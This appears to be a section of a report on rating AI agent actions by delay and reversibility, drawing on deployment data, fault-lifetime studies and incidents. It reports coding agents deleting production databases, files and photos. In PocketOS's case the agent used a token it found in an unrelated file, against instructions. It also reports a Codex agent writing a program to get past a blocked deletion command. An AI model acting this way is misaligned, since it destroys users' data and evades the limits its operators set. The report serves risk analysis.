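*Merging* the pull request adds the change to the main version. Customers still see the old page, and a programmer can restore the earlier code exactly with a second change that cancels the first. (A later section covers tests of how well agents recover lost work with Git, the usual program for tracking versions.) But at many companies a merge automatically starts all the later steps, so one tool call can release a change to customers.

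*Automated tests* are small programs that run parts of the software and check the results against the expected results. They take minutes and usually run before the merge and again before the release. They expose faults that somebody thought to check for, such as an order total that leaves out the delivery charge. They are less reliable when the agent wrote both the code and the tests, because both can contain the same misunderstanding.

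In a *staged release*, the company gives the new version to a few customers first, while monitoring software compares their error rate with everyone else's. What this exposes depends on how many orders pass through. If a fault affects each order with probability *p*, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* orders is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

A release to 5% of the grocery company's customers covers about 1,000 orders a day. A fault that crashes every order shows up within a couple of minutes, but one that crashes 1 order in 10,000 has about a 10% chance of appearing on the first day.

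The *full release* gives the new version to everyone. With 20,000 orders a day, the rarer crash now has an 86% chance of appearing within a day. The full release also exposes faults that depend on heavy traffic. Faults in jobs that rarely run, such as monthly billing, may take weeks to appear no matter how many customers have the new version.

A *rollback* puts the previous version back on the company's servers. It takes minutes if the company has kept a copy ready to run. It has no fixed deadline, but it gets harder as programmers add changes that depend on the faulty one.

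### Faults that pass every stage

Suppose the agent's new page crashes for any customer who has no phone number on file. If one customer in twenty has none, the monitoring software detects the errors minutes into the staged release and triggers a rollback before most customers see the new page.

Now suppose the page works, but saving it also resets a setting that controls whether the company may replace out-of-stock items. Customers who chose "never" now have "allow". Both values are valid, so no test fails and the error rate doesn't change. A customer can see the new setting immediately but has no reason to look. They may find out only when soy milk arrives in place of oat milk. Support staff treat the first complaints as packing mistakes. The first wrong item might arrive on day 4, and an employee might connect the complaints on day 24, long after a two-day staged release has ended.

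A security flaw can take even longer to show its effects. Suppose a customer can open anyone else's profile by changing a number in the page's web address. Ordinary customers never try this. A programmer reading the code could spot the flaw before the merge, but it does no harm until someone exploits it, perhaps years later. Even then, the company may not find out, because a thief has no reason to report it.

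All three faults could come from the same tool call. The delay after a deployment depends on a fault that nobody knows about yet, whereas someone can estimate a card payment's delay before sending the money, since statement and settlement dates are known in advance. A rating made before a deployment therefore needs a range of delays, with some idea of how likely each is, because a single figure would be misleading.

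### What a rollback leaves behind

Rolling back the profile page stops it from resetting more settings, but leaves the wrong ones in the database. By day 24, customers have saved thousands of profiles. The company could restore the whole database from a backup made before the release, but that would erase more than three weeks of orders. It could instead compare the backup with the current records and list every setting that went from "never" to "allow". Some of those customers will have made the change themselves, and the records look the same either way. The best repair is probably to set them all back to "never" and email the customers, which makes the damage compensable.

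That repair also has a deadline, because it needs the old backup. If it takes one day, the three delays from the first section add up to

4 + 20 + 1 = 25 days

A company that keeps backups for 30 days can recover what its customers chose. If it keeps them for 14 days, it can still restore the old code exactly, but it has lost its record of those choices.

A *database migration*, which changes how a database organises its data, can also prevent a rollback. Suppose the agent combines the "first name" and "last name" columns into one "full name" column and deletes the originals. Restoring the old code would then break the site, because that code uses the deleted columns. The agent can't reliably split the names again, since "Maria del Carmen Ruiz" could be divided in several places. Programmers often avoid this problem by adding the new column first and keeping both versions up to date for a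 few weeks before deleting the old columns. Only the deletion is then hard to undo, so it can have a stricter rating than the rest of the migration.

An agent might publish code that contains the password for the company's payment service. Deleting the line leaves the password in the version history, and erasing the history doesn't remove copies that other people have made. As with the emailed salary list, this is a disclosure once somebody has read it, but the company can make the password useless by cancelling it and issuing a new one. That works well if nobody has used the password yet, but it can't recover customers' payment details that someone has already downloaded.

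A rollback also reaches only the machines that the company controls. Software that customers install themselves must be corrected on every copy, which can take a long time. Przymus, Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades*, studied 6,464 security flaws in the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Its developers maintain several versions at once, and they fixed newer versions sooner, while older versions kept unresolved flaws. A flaw's severity had almost no bearing on how quickly they fixed it.

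### How long faults stay in code

Most data on recovery from failed deployments cover faults like the crash. DORA, a long-running research programme on software delivery, tracks the *change failure rate* (the percentage of deployments that need an urgent fix or a rollback) and the *failed deployment recovery time*. Both measures include only failures that somebody has noticed. The grocery company's reset settings would not be included until day 24, and the security flaw might never be.

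CircleCI (2026), which runs automated tests for software teams, reported that the typical team took 72 minutes to get its checks passing again after a failure, 13% longer than a year earlier. Only 70.8% of runs on the main version of teams' code succeeded, the lowest share in over five years. These figures come from CircleCI's own customers and appear to describe failed checks, many of which would have stopped a change before release, so they are weak evidence of how quickly teams repair a live service.

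The delays for security flaws are far longer. In *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022) collected 5,914 vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker could exploit) from 11 open-source projects. They measured the time from the change that introduced each flaw to the change that finally fixed it. The mean was 1,501 days, or just over four years, and the median was 1,078 days. Project averages ranged from 758 days for the web browser Chromium to 3,169 for the network tool Tcpdump. These lifetimes combine the time to observable effect, the time to notice and the response time.

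Finding the change that introduced a flaw is difficult. People had already traced it by hand for 1,171 of the vulnerabilities. For the others, Alexopoulos and colleagues looked up when programmers had last edited the lines around each fix and took a weighted average of those dates. On the hand-traced cases, this method overestimated the mean lifetime by 117 days. Its errors had a standard deviation of about two and a half years, so its estimates are useful as averages but not for any single flaw.

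The lifetimes closely followed an exponential curve, on which the share of flaws still in the code after *t* days is

e^(−*t*/1501)

On this curve, programmers have fixed only 2% of the flaws after 30 days and 22% after a year. The curve also implies that an old flaw is no closer to discovery than a new one, so a flaw that has already lasted four years will last about another four on average.

Most of the time between a flaw's introduction and its fix passes before anyone knows about the flaw. GitHub's *2020 State of the Octoverse* (2021) estimated that a flaw typically went undisclosed for 218 weeks and was then fixed in 4.4 weeks. The first figure is probably too high, because the report counted every version that a flaw might have affected, but even half of it would be far longer than the time to a fix.

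Ordinary bugs tend to surface sooner. *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20* (Qu, 2026) analyzes 125,183 Linux kernel bugs whose fixes carry a tag naming the change that caused them. The median bug lasted 0.7 years and the mean was 2.1 years, but 13.5% lasted more than five. One of the oldest dates from August 2006, when a programmer fixing one fault accidentally introduced another that, in rare conditions, stopped the kernel from releasing some of the memory it had reserved. Reproducing the problem took about 20 minutes of running one particular test in a loop, and the fix came in August 2025.

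All these studies include only flaws that people have found. A flaw that is still hidden has no end date, so it isn't in the data, and the longest-lasting flaws are the most likely to be missing. As Qu points out, a bug introduced in 2022 can't yet have a lifetime of ten years, so recent code always looks better than it will turn out to be. A later section covers the statistics of effects that nobody has seen yet.

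How long a bug survives also depends on how hard people look for it. Beale (2026) found in *Security Fix Dynamics* that programmers fixed kernel code of any given age at a nearly constant rate from 2018 to 2025. By the third quarter of 2026, they were fixing code more than six months old at about three times that rate, adjusted for better record-keeping. The contents of an old change stay the same, so the rise almost certainly reflects better detection. AI tools are the most likely cause, since programmers declared AI assistance in 30% of these fixes and many of the others came from people who had never fixed kernel code before.

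The median age of the vulnerabilities that programmers fixed rose from 3.1–3.4 years to 4.9 years in 2026 because better tools were clearing out old flaws, not because detection had slowed. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, found a similar pattern across public vulnerability records. Reports of severe flaws at least a decade old became several times more common in 2026, while the time from a report to a fix barely changed. Flaws in code that an agent deploys today may therefore be found sooner than the older lifetimes suggest, but nobody can measure that yet.

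The repair doesn't grow with the delay. Beale found that the median security fix changed seven lines, whether the bug was less than a year old or more than four. But damage outside the code can grow, such as the number of customers with the wrong setting.

### What a revert rate can show

A *revert* is a change that cancels an earlier one. Counting reverts is an easy, but not necessarily reliable, way to check whether agents are deploying worse code.

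*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief asked them in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The study used records of 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, when about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written work. The researchers estimate that developers' own use of AI multiplied output by about 1.5. They could not tell how much of the remaining increase, which reached all developers at once, was also due to AI.

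The share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly in the study by He and colleagues. This share is a proxy for the share of pull requests that were later reverted. Reverts per developer rose by a factor of 1.4, but pull requests of all kinds rose by a factor of 1.8.

They also checked whether developers had to fix their AI-written changes soon afterwards. In the seven days after merging one, developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix to the same project than after merging other changes. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature, which suggests that they were mostly busier.

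This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. If AI-written changes had often crashed the company's product, reverts would probably have jumped. But a revert happens only after somebody notices a fault and decides to remove the change. The grocery company's security flaw would not produce a revert until someone found it. Even the reset settings might not produce one, because by day 24 a programmer might find it easier to write a small correction.

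Rapid growth in output also lowers the revert share. Suppose a company reverts 2% of its changes, always three months after merging them, and its monthly output doubles over ten months. In the tenth month, it reverts changes from a month when output was about 19% lower, so reverts make up only about 1.6% of the current total, even though the code is no better. He and colleagues acknowledge this dilution and note that their measures don't cover defects, incidents or code that is hard to maintain.

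The company's reviewers also had less chance to notice faults before release. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated AI review spread from about 19% of pull requests to 84%, and may have caught some of the faults that people no longer looked for. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) also found a decline in human review across 224 organisations. By June 2026, human reviewers wrote 36% as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted pull requests as they had on pull requests in early 2024. The figure for other pull requests was 46%, so review declined there as well.

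Some fixes need further fixes, which a short observation period can miss. In Beale's kernel data, for every 1,000 fixes made from 2018 to 2023, programmers had recorded 24 follow-up fixes after 30 days, 52 after 180 days and 84 after three years. A study that stopped at 30 days would have missed more than two-thirds of the follow-ups recorded by year three.

A fall in early follow-ups is hard to interpret for the same reason. Follow-ups to security fixes within 90 days dropped from 44 per 1,000 in 2025 to 25 in mid-2026. The newer fixes may be better, or programmers may be too busy with old code to check them. Beale suggests that waiting will help settle this. The count will stay low if the newer fixes are better, but it should return to its usual level within one to two years if programmers are only checking them later.

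### Longer-term evidence on AI-written code

Several research groups have followed AI-written code for longer by recording when somebody changes or deletes each line. *Will It Survive?* (2026) tracked 648,959 lines in 215 open-source projects. With every pull request weighted equally, the agents' lines were about 17% less likely to be modified at any given time after the merge than human-written lines in the same project.

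Other studies disagreed, so Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, tested how much the method affects whether agent code appears to outlast human code. They ran 88 analyses on 854,139 lines, varying choices such as how to follow a line that moves and what counts as a modification. Code from agents working under a developer's supervision, mostly GitHub Copilot, lasted longer than human code in more of the analyses than chance would explain. The result for Devin, an agent that works more independently, depended on the statistics. In 15 of the 22 analyses that treated every line as independent, people modified Devin's code sooner than human code. When the researchers allowed for one edit often changing many lines in a project, this was true in only 3, no more than when they shuffled the labels at random.

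Rahman and colleagues also re-examined Xia and Miller's finding that agents' code lasted about as long as human code but underwent defect-fixing changes at about 1.5 times the rate. The higher rate would be more worrying than a difference in survival, but it depended on how the researchers identified defect fixes. The evidence so far therefore doesn't show that AI-written code is generally less durable, and it leaves open whether that code has more defects.

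Survival is also an imperfect measure of quality. Programmers rewrite good code when a product changes and leave faulty code alone until they discover the fault. Rahman and colleagues followed every line for at least five months. Programmers would have found and fixed only about a tenth of security flaws in five months, according to the curve that Alexopoulos and colleagues fitted.

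## Permission changes, and the PocketOS database deletion

A faulty permission change may do nothing until someone uses the access it gives, whereas faulty code starts running as soon as a company releases it. Suppose a letting agency has an AI agent manage its online files. A photographer needs some pictures of a flat, so the agent changes their folder to "anyone with the link can view" and emails her the link. The link also gives access to a subfolder with scans of tenants' passports, but she has no reason to open it.

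### Granting access

An agent can also widen access by giving a person or program a *role*, which is a named set of permissions such as "editor" or "administrator". Or it can create an *access token*, a string of characters that a program presents instead of a password. In either case, the service records the new rule and applies it to later requests, usually within seconds or a few minutes.

The agency could see the new setting at once on the folder's sharing page, but nothing else looks different. The photographer downloads her pictures and forgets about the link. Five months later she might forward the link to an assistant, who opens the passport scans. If she never forwards it, the mistake may do no harm.

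The delay depends on what other people do, as with a security flaw in deployed code. Unlike the flaw, the setting is visible from the start, so someone could notice it during nearly all of the delay, as was the case when the agent switched off renewal of the web address.

People usually notice sooner when an agent removes access by mistake than when it grants too much. A colleague who loses access to the accounts will complain the next time she needs them. Hardly anyone complains about having too much access, so the agency has to look for permissions that are too wide. Until it finds them, the agent may make the same mistake with every new folder (a later section covers how delay lets repeated actions build up).

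### Taking access back

Closing the link takes seconds. If nobody has opened the subfolder, this makes the scans private again with no further work. If the assistant has opened it, the agency has already disclosed the passport details, and closing the link only prevents further visits. The change can therefore become irreversible without anyone at the agency doing anything.

The agency needs a record of who opened the files to find out which case it is in. Suppose the file service keeps such records for 90 days and the agency finds the open link after 150 days. The records show no visits to the subfolder, but they don't cover the first 60 days, so the agency may have to warn its tenants about a disclosure that may never have happened. To learn everything the mistake did, the agency had to check within 90 days of the link being opened, a separate deadline from any for undoing the mistake.

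Revoking one permission may also leave others in place. An administrator can create tokens or appoint a second administrator, and on some services both remain after the first administrator loses that role. Some services check only a token's signature and expiry date, so a revoked token keeps working until it expires. The used approval tokens in Zheng and colleagues' paper worked again for a similar reason.

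The arguments of the tool call are a good guide to the rating here. A token's *scope* (what it gives access to) limits the worst harm it can do, and its expiry date limits how long anyone can misuse it. Expiry is particularly useful because it ends access even if nobody has noticed a mistake. If the photographer's link had expired after a week, her assistant could not have used it five months later.

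### Unused permissions and undetected intruders

Most organisations grant far more access than anyone uses. Microsoft's *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* found that people and programs used only 1% of the permissions they had been granted. The figure measures how much access is open to misuse while serving no current purpose, but not how often or how soon anyone misuses it. It also counts a permission as unused if nobody needed it while Microsoft was measuring, and some permissions, such as the right to restore a database from a backup, are valuable even if they are needed only once in several years.

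Figures on intruders come closer to measuring a delay. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, reported in *M-Trends 2025* that intruders in the cases it investigated in 2024 went undetected for a median of 11 days. The median was 10 days when the organisation found the intruder itself and 26 days when an outsider, such as the police, told it. It was 5 days when the attackers announced themselves, usually to demand a ransom, so a short time can mean that the attackers were in a hurry rather than that the victim was watching closely.

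Mandiant counts from the day the intruder gets in, which may be long after someone granted the access. If a token sits in a file for a year before a thief uses it, and the company detects the thief 11 days later, Mandiant counts 11 days, even though the token was created 376 days before the detection. The data also leave out intruders nobody has found.

When an agent misuses a token that its own company created, the requests come from a legitimate account, so they may not look like an intrusion. But an agent isn't usually trying to hide, and some of the things it can do with a token are easy to notice.

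### A token in an unrelated file

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and customer records. In April 2026 it kept its database with Railway, a company that hosts other companies' software. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the deletion of that database to Friday 24 April. PocketOS's founder, Crane, posted the fullest account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the next day.

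The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing routine work in PocketOS's *staging* environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it found a login credential that didn't match. It decided to fix this by deleting a *volume*, a unit of storage on Railway. It looked for a token that would let it do so and found one in a file unrelated to the task. It then deleted the volume with a single request to Railway's *API*, the interface programs use to give Railway instructions. The volume held the *production* database, which contained real customers' records.

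According to Crane, the deletion took nine seconds. That figure excludes the time the token had already been in the file and the weekend that PocketOS's customers then spent without their data.

Crane had created the token to add and remove web addresses for PocketOS's services. Neither he nor Railway has said when. In Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab describes the token only as "long-lived". Because only the date of the first known harm is available, the delay between the token's creation and that harm could have been weeks or years.

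Crane and Abdelwahab agree that the token could delete production volumes but disagree about why. Crane wrote that every Railway token had full power over the account and that customers had asked for narrower ones for years. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, including some for a single project or environment, and that this one had the widest scope available. He also conceded that Railway's process for creating tokens didn't make the choice of scope obvious.

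Both descriptions can be largely right, because they concern different limits. The narrower tokens Abdelwahab describes limit where a program can act, while Crane wanted to limit what it can do there. A token limited to staging would have protected the production database, but it could not have been used to manage PocketOS's live web addresses. A production token could have been used for that and, going by Abdelwahab's description, probably to delete the volume too.

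PocketOS had instructed the agent not to run destructive commands unless the user asked for them. When Crane questioned the agent afterwards, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. This explanation, which headlines called a confession, is weak evidence about the cause, because a language model generates such text from the conversation and does not read it from a log of what produced the request. The request itself is better evidence. It carried a valid token, and Railway's API executed it without requiring confirmation.

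### How the data came back

Crane noticed the deletion and was writing to Railway's executives on X within ten minutes. But the volume's backups also seemed to be gone. Railway's documentation warned that wiping a volume deletes its backups, and the most recent copy Crane could find was three months old.

He restored that copy, which got his customers working again with a three-month gap in their records. On Saturday morning people arrived to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of their reservations. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. The newest firms no longer had accounts in the database, but Stripe was still billing them, and Crane expected that mismatch to take weeks to fix. At this stage the deletion looked compensable at best.

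More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover any of the data, but it later recovered all of it. Crane announced the recovery on Sunday 26 April, according to Leib (2026) in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, or on the 27th, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Either way, the data were missing for roughly two days. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told Leib that his team restored the backups within 30 minutes of connecting with Crane, and Crane gave the same figure.

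Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site for every customer, even those who haven't set up backups, in case of fire or hardware failure. He also writes that the request made PocketOS's ordinary backups "look unavailable", whereas Crane believed it had destroyed them. Abdelwahab doesn't say outright which copy Railway used. The disaster backup seems more likely, but either way PocketOS could neither see the copy nor restore it without Railway.

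The repair itself took almost none of the two days, most of which went on getting the problem to someone who knew that a copy existed and could restore it. Crane's post eventually drew more than 6.8 million views, and most small companies that lose a database can't count on that much attention.

### Rating the token and the deletion

The incident involved two actions with nearly opposite ratings. Crane created the token himself, but an agent could have done the same, so it is fair to rate the token's creation as an agent action.

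| | Creating the token | Deleting the volume |
|---|---|---|
| Time to observable effect | Immediate for someone who knew what the token permitted; for anyone watching the database, unknown, ending on 24 April | Seconds |
| Time to notice | Until after the deletion | Under ten minutes |
| Response time | Seconds to revoke the token, plus the work of replacing it | About two days |
| Undo window | Until someone misused the token | None that PocketOS could use alone; Railway's copy lasted at least two days |
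| What reversal restores | The earlier permissions, but nothing done with the token | The database, but not the lost weekend |

Creating a token that can delete a database is dangerous even though anybody can revoke the token in a moment, because nobody revokes a token before noticing the danger. At PocketOS, nobody noticed until the deletion. Someone rating these actions in isolation would probably worry about the deletion but approve the token. A cautious rating for creating a token would instead take the class of the worst action that the token permits, unless the token expires soon. This is strict, but the user can relax it by choosing a narrower scope or a shorter life.

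Railway's own connection for agents works similarly. It uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. According to Abdelwahab, the user picks which projects an agent may reach, and the tokens are short-lived and never stored in a file on the user's computer. Crane objected that Railway had built this connection on the same permission system that failed him, so short-lived tokens may solve only part of the problem. An agent could still misuse a new token, even if it could no longer find an old one by accident.

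The deletion is harder to classify, because it turned out better than anyone at PocketOS could have known beforehand. It proved reversible, but PocketOS could not restore the database without help, so the deletion fails one of Waghmare and Sufi's conditions for exact restoration. That condition is more useful for rating the action in advance, because a customer deciding whether to let an agent delete volumes should not count on a copy it cannot see, kept for an unknown period by a company that may take two days to answer.

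Within days, Railway also made a change that altered the rating for the same action. Until then, deleting a volume through Railway's website started a 48-hour grace period, but deleting it through the API took effect at once. Railway confirmed that it had extended the grace period to the API in a reply to sungkhum in the forum thread *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?* A rating for "delete a Railway volume" therefore needs to record the date and whether the deletion goes through the website or the API.

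A 48-hour grace period would have been long enough for Crane, who noticed the deletion in minutes, but it would not always be. If an agent deletes a volume at 5 p.m. on a Friday, and nobody uses that volume until staff return at 9 a.m. on Monday, they will notice the loss 64 hours after the deletion and 16 hours after the grace period ended.

### Where the spare copy is

The PocketOS recovery gave at least one other Railway customer false hope. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a database owner posting as docrocket-mad asked for help on Railway's forum about 20 minutes after losing bookings, customer records and financial records. A command run inside the production database had deleted a whole group of tables. The owner doesn't say whether a person or an agent ran it.

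The owner cited Railway's article about disaster backups and asked for the same treatment, but the reply marked as the solution on the forum rejected the request. PocketOS's agent had deleted a volume, which is part of Railway's infrastructure, and Railway had safeguards for that. In this case the volume was intact and working, and only its contents were gone. Railway could not reverse a command run inside a customer's database unless the customer had made backups.

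The reply does not explain why a disaster backup of the volume, if one existed, would not have contained the missing tables. Deleting the whole volume turned out to be recoverable, but Railway could not undo a command that emptied it. Noticing within 20 minutes made no difference, because Railway had no window for undoing the command.

The outcome of an earlier deletion also depended on a hidden copy. Fortune (2026) reported in March that an agent had deleted the database holding years of course data for DataTalks.Club, which offers free courses in data and machine learning. In Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Alexey Grigorev, who runs DataTalks.Club, says he was using Claude Code with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources. Terraform relies on a *state file*, which lists the resources it manages.

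Grigorev's new laptop didn't have the state file, so Terraform treated his existing systems as missing and began to create duplicates. He stopped it and asked the agent to delete only the duplicates. Partway through, the agent unpacked an archive from his old computer, which put the real state file in the working folder. The agent then suggested running `terraform destroy`, which deletes everything listed in the state file. Grigorev agreed, believing that the file still listed only duplicates.

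Requiring a person's approval did not help, because Grigorev approved a command whose effect had changed without his knowledge. Rating the call by its arguments, which works well for payments, would not have helped either. The command is the same whether the state file lists a few spare duplicates or the business's entire infrastructure, so someone would have to read the file before rating it.

He noticed almost at once, when the website failed to load. He wasn't worried, because Amazon Web Services (AWS) backed up the database every night. Then he found that deleting the database had deleted the backups too. Before he could report the problem, he had to buy a better support plan, which added about 10% to his bill. AWS answered in 40 minutes and told him that it still had a copy he couldn't see. It took another 24 hours to make the copy available, whereas Railway restored Crane's data quickly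 once Crane reached the right person.

Grigorev now exports a copy each night to storage that neither the database nor Terraform controls. This changes the rating of any future deletion more than a better agent would, because he can restore the copy himself and lose at most a day's work. But he kept everything in one AWS account, so an agent with full rights over the account could presumably delete the copy too. He thinks denying an agent access is safer than blocking particular commands. He recalls a post about OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, which was blocked from running a deletion command and wrote a short program that did the same thing.

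Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reported in November 2026 that Claude had deleted a year of William Baude's constitutional law lecture notes, along with his current syllabus. Baude, who teaches at the University of Chicago, recovered the files through Dropbox. Dropbox tells its users that it keeps deleted files for at least 30 days, so Baude could have known before he gave the agent the job how long he would have to undo a deletion. If the files had been on a laptop with no backup, the deletion would have been permanent.

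Even on one computer, the window for recovering a file depends on how the agent deletes it. NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack* describes how Anthropic's agent Claude Cowork deleted more than 15,000 of an investor's family photos. Photos deleted by hand normally go to the Trash and can be restored from there, but the agent used a typed command that bypasses the Trash. Ordinary recovery tools failed, and the investor got the photos back only because Apple's iCloud service had kept them and its support staff knew where to look.

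We can't tell from these cases how often backups save people from an agent's mistakes, because we only have the cases that someone chose to report. Some are also hard to check. In September 2026, TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'* reported a claim that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds, but the claim was based on a Reddit post that its writer had since removed.

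Other incidents blamed on AI agents turn out not to involve one. In October a Swedish newspaper reported that an AI agent had deleted a finished series of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige*. Priestley (2026) reports in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* that the broadcaster, TV4, investigated and blamed human error and a failed backup. The raw footage survived, so the producers could edit the series again, but its launch moved from November into 2027. Anyone rating the deletion beforehand would have seen that a backup was in place and called it reversible, and only a trial restoration would have shown otherwise.

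## Schemes that rate both delay and reversibility

Few published schemes rate both delay and reversibility. The clearest precedent comes from environmental science, where researchers began scoring hazards separately on each in the 1990s.

### Eight criteria for environmental hazards

The precedent is a 1998 report by the German Advisory Council on Global Change (WBGU), which advises the German government. The report, *World in Transition*, is about managing global environmental risks, and Andreas Klinke and Ortwin Renn were mainly responsible for how it classifies them. Klinke and Renn explained the classification in *Prometheus Unbound* (1999) and presented it to readers of the journal *Risk Analysis* in *A New Approach to Risk Evaluation and Management* (2002).

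Risk analysts often multiply the probability of some damage by its size. Klinke and Renn keep those two criteria and add six more. Half of the new ones concern time or repair:

- *Reversibility*: whether people can restore the situation that existed before the damage, for example by replanting a forest or cleaning polluted water.
- *Delay effect*: a long latency between the event that starts the trouble and the damage itself.
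- *Persistency*: how long the damage lasts.

The rest cover how uncertain the estimates are, how widely the damage spreads and how much public conflict the risk provokes.

Delay and reversibility need separate scores because harm that appears quickly is not always easier to undo. Dams are one of Klinke and Renn's examples of a small chance of very large damage. If a dam bursts, the flood reaches people within hours, and any deaths are permanent. Fertiliser running into a lake may take years to fill the water with algae, but people can often clean the lake afterwards.

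Klinke and Renn's eight criteria would give 256 combinations even if each could only be high or low. They instead use six classes, which they base on the most extreme features of each risk and name after figures from Greek myth. A long delay puts a risk in the class Cassandra, named after the prophetess whose correct warnings nobody believed. Climate change and the loss of biological diversity are typical examples. The damage is likely and large, but it is so far off that people feel safe and use the hope that someone will find a remedy in time as an excuse for doing nothing.

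As with a sent email, the same hazard can fall into two classes, depending on which effect someone is rating. Gradual climate change is in the Cassandra class, while the collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet is in Pythia, the class for risks whose probability and damage nobody can estimate.

Only part of this applies to AI agents. In a Cassandra case, experts know what is coming and have to persuade everyone else. When an agent makes a folder of passport scans accessible to anyone with the link, nobody has warned of the harm, and somebody first has to find the mistake. Klinke and Renn also measure delay up to when the damage occurs, not to when someone could first see a consequence. For the open folder, the two were five months apart. Their table of classes grades delay only as "high" and gives no number of years.

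### A taxonomy of phone actions

*From Interaction to Impact* (Zhang, Schoop and colleagues, 2024) contains a similar pair of ratings for AI agents that operate phone apps. The researchers, from Apple and the University of Washington, wanted to describe what happens after an agent taps a button, so that agents could judge when to stop and ask.

Their first draft covered reversibility but not delay. They then held four one-hour workshops with a total of 12 experts in language models, AI safety or software that interprets screens. The experts imagined a voice assistant acting for them while their hands and eyes were busy, listed actions it should confirm with them first, and suggested changes to the draft.

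The final taxonomy has 10 categories. Four describe the user's intent and the action's effects on the screen, the user and other people. Two cover whether repeating the action makes a difference and whether its result depends on outside conditions. The remaining four, which concern delay and reversal, are reversibility, rollback effects, execution verification and impact scope.

*Reversibility* has five values:

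- *Instantly reversible*: a single step undoes the action, such as switching dark mode off again.
- *Multiple steps required*: the user restores a deleted account after proving that it was theirs.
- *Multiple steps within a time limit*: the user retracts a message in an app that allows two minutes.
- *Multi-stage*: the answer changes as a process moves on. The user can simply cancel an order before it ships, but has to return the goods afterwards.
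- *Irreversible without external actions*: only someone else can undo it, such as a customer service team that restores a deleted account.

The time limit and the change of stage came from the workshops and fit the cases in earlier sections well. A card payment is multi-stage because the plumber can cancel it while it is pending but has to issue a refund once it has posted. The time limit corresponds to the undo window, but the label records only that a limit exists, so a message with a two-minute limit and a card payment with a 60-day limit get the same rating.

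The taxonomy has no label for an action that nobody can reverse. The salary list emailed to a supplier would have to be labelled "irreversible without external actions", although no external action can make the supplier's staff forget it. The experts discussed sensitive information that people cannot "unsee", but the taxonomy covers it under effects on other users.

*Rollback effects* describe what a reversal leaves behind. The earlier state may return completely, traces of the change may remain (such as an editing history), or the reversal may have side effects (such as a confirmation email for a cancelled order). This separates how hard an action is to undo from how completely it can be undone, two properties that Zhai and colleagues' four classes combine.

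*Execution verification* is whether the user can confirm in the app that the action worked or has to check somewhere else. In the paper's example, someone uses a phone to turn off a garden watering system, but the command never arrives. The user may not find out until they get an unexpectedly high water bill.

*Impact scope*, the category closest to a delay rating, has three values. Sending a direct message has an *immediate* impact. Watching many videos of one type has an *enduring or subtle* impact, because it changes what the app recommends later. Taking a screenshot that shows a password has an impact *in the future*, if someone finds the image. One expert accidentally changed the difficulty level in a language-learning app and did not notice at first, but the change later affected her progress.

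These three values mix several properties. "Enduring" describes how long an effect lasts, "subtle" how hard it is to spot, and "future" when it begins. The language learner's mistake took effect at once, lasted a long time and was hard to spot, so two of the three labels fit it. Zhang and colleagues' own table of categories lists a screenshot of private information as a future impact, while the examples they gave to the language models label a nearly identical screenshot "enduring or subtle". Klinke and Renn avoid part of this problem by scoring persistency and delay separately.

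### Testing the taxonomy on 250 recordings

Existing collections of recorded phone tasks mostly cover browsing and searching, so Zhang and colleagues made their own. They asked 15 people to operate a virtual iPhone in a web browser, using test accounts for many of 97 common apps. The participants looked for actions they would not want an agent to take unsupervised, described each one and recorded the screens leading up to it. This produced 250 recordings, or *traces*, averaging 5.3 screens each.

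A team of 16 trained annotators then labeled the traces. Two people rated each trace using the taxonomy, and a third settled any disagreement. The annotators also gave each action an overall impact level, based on how much control they would want. "Minimum" meant an agent could go ahead alone, "moderate" meant it should check first, and "significant" meant the annotator would want to take over.

The annotators set aside 41 traces that did not complete the intended action. Of the other 209, they rated 23.9% significant, 49.3% moderate and 26.8% minimum. These shares don't measure how often agents take risky actions, because the participants were looking for such actions. In samples from two older collections, the annotators rated only 7.8% of AndroidControl traces and 1.9% of MoTIF traces moderate or higher.

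The researchers compared the annotators' labels with those of five models: GPT-4 with text only, GPT-4 with screenshots, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, and Apple's MM1.5 and Ferret-UI. All five are now outdated. The researchers tried up to four prompts for each model, starting with one that only asked for the impact level and then adding the taxonomy, worked examples and step-by-step reasoning.

GPT-4 with screenshots and the fullest prompt scored highest on the overall impact level, at 58.4%. Always answering "moderate" would have scored 49.3%, only about nine percentage points lower. The models also tended to overstate impact. GPT-4 rated clearing an already empty calculator history as significant, perhaps because it associated deletion with danger.

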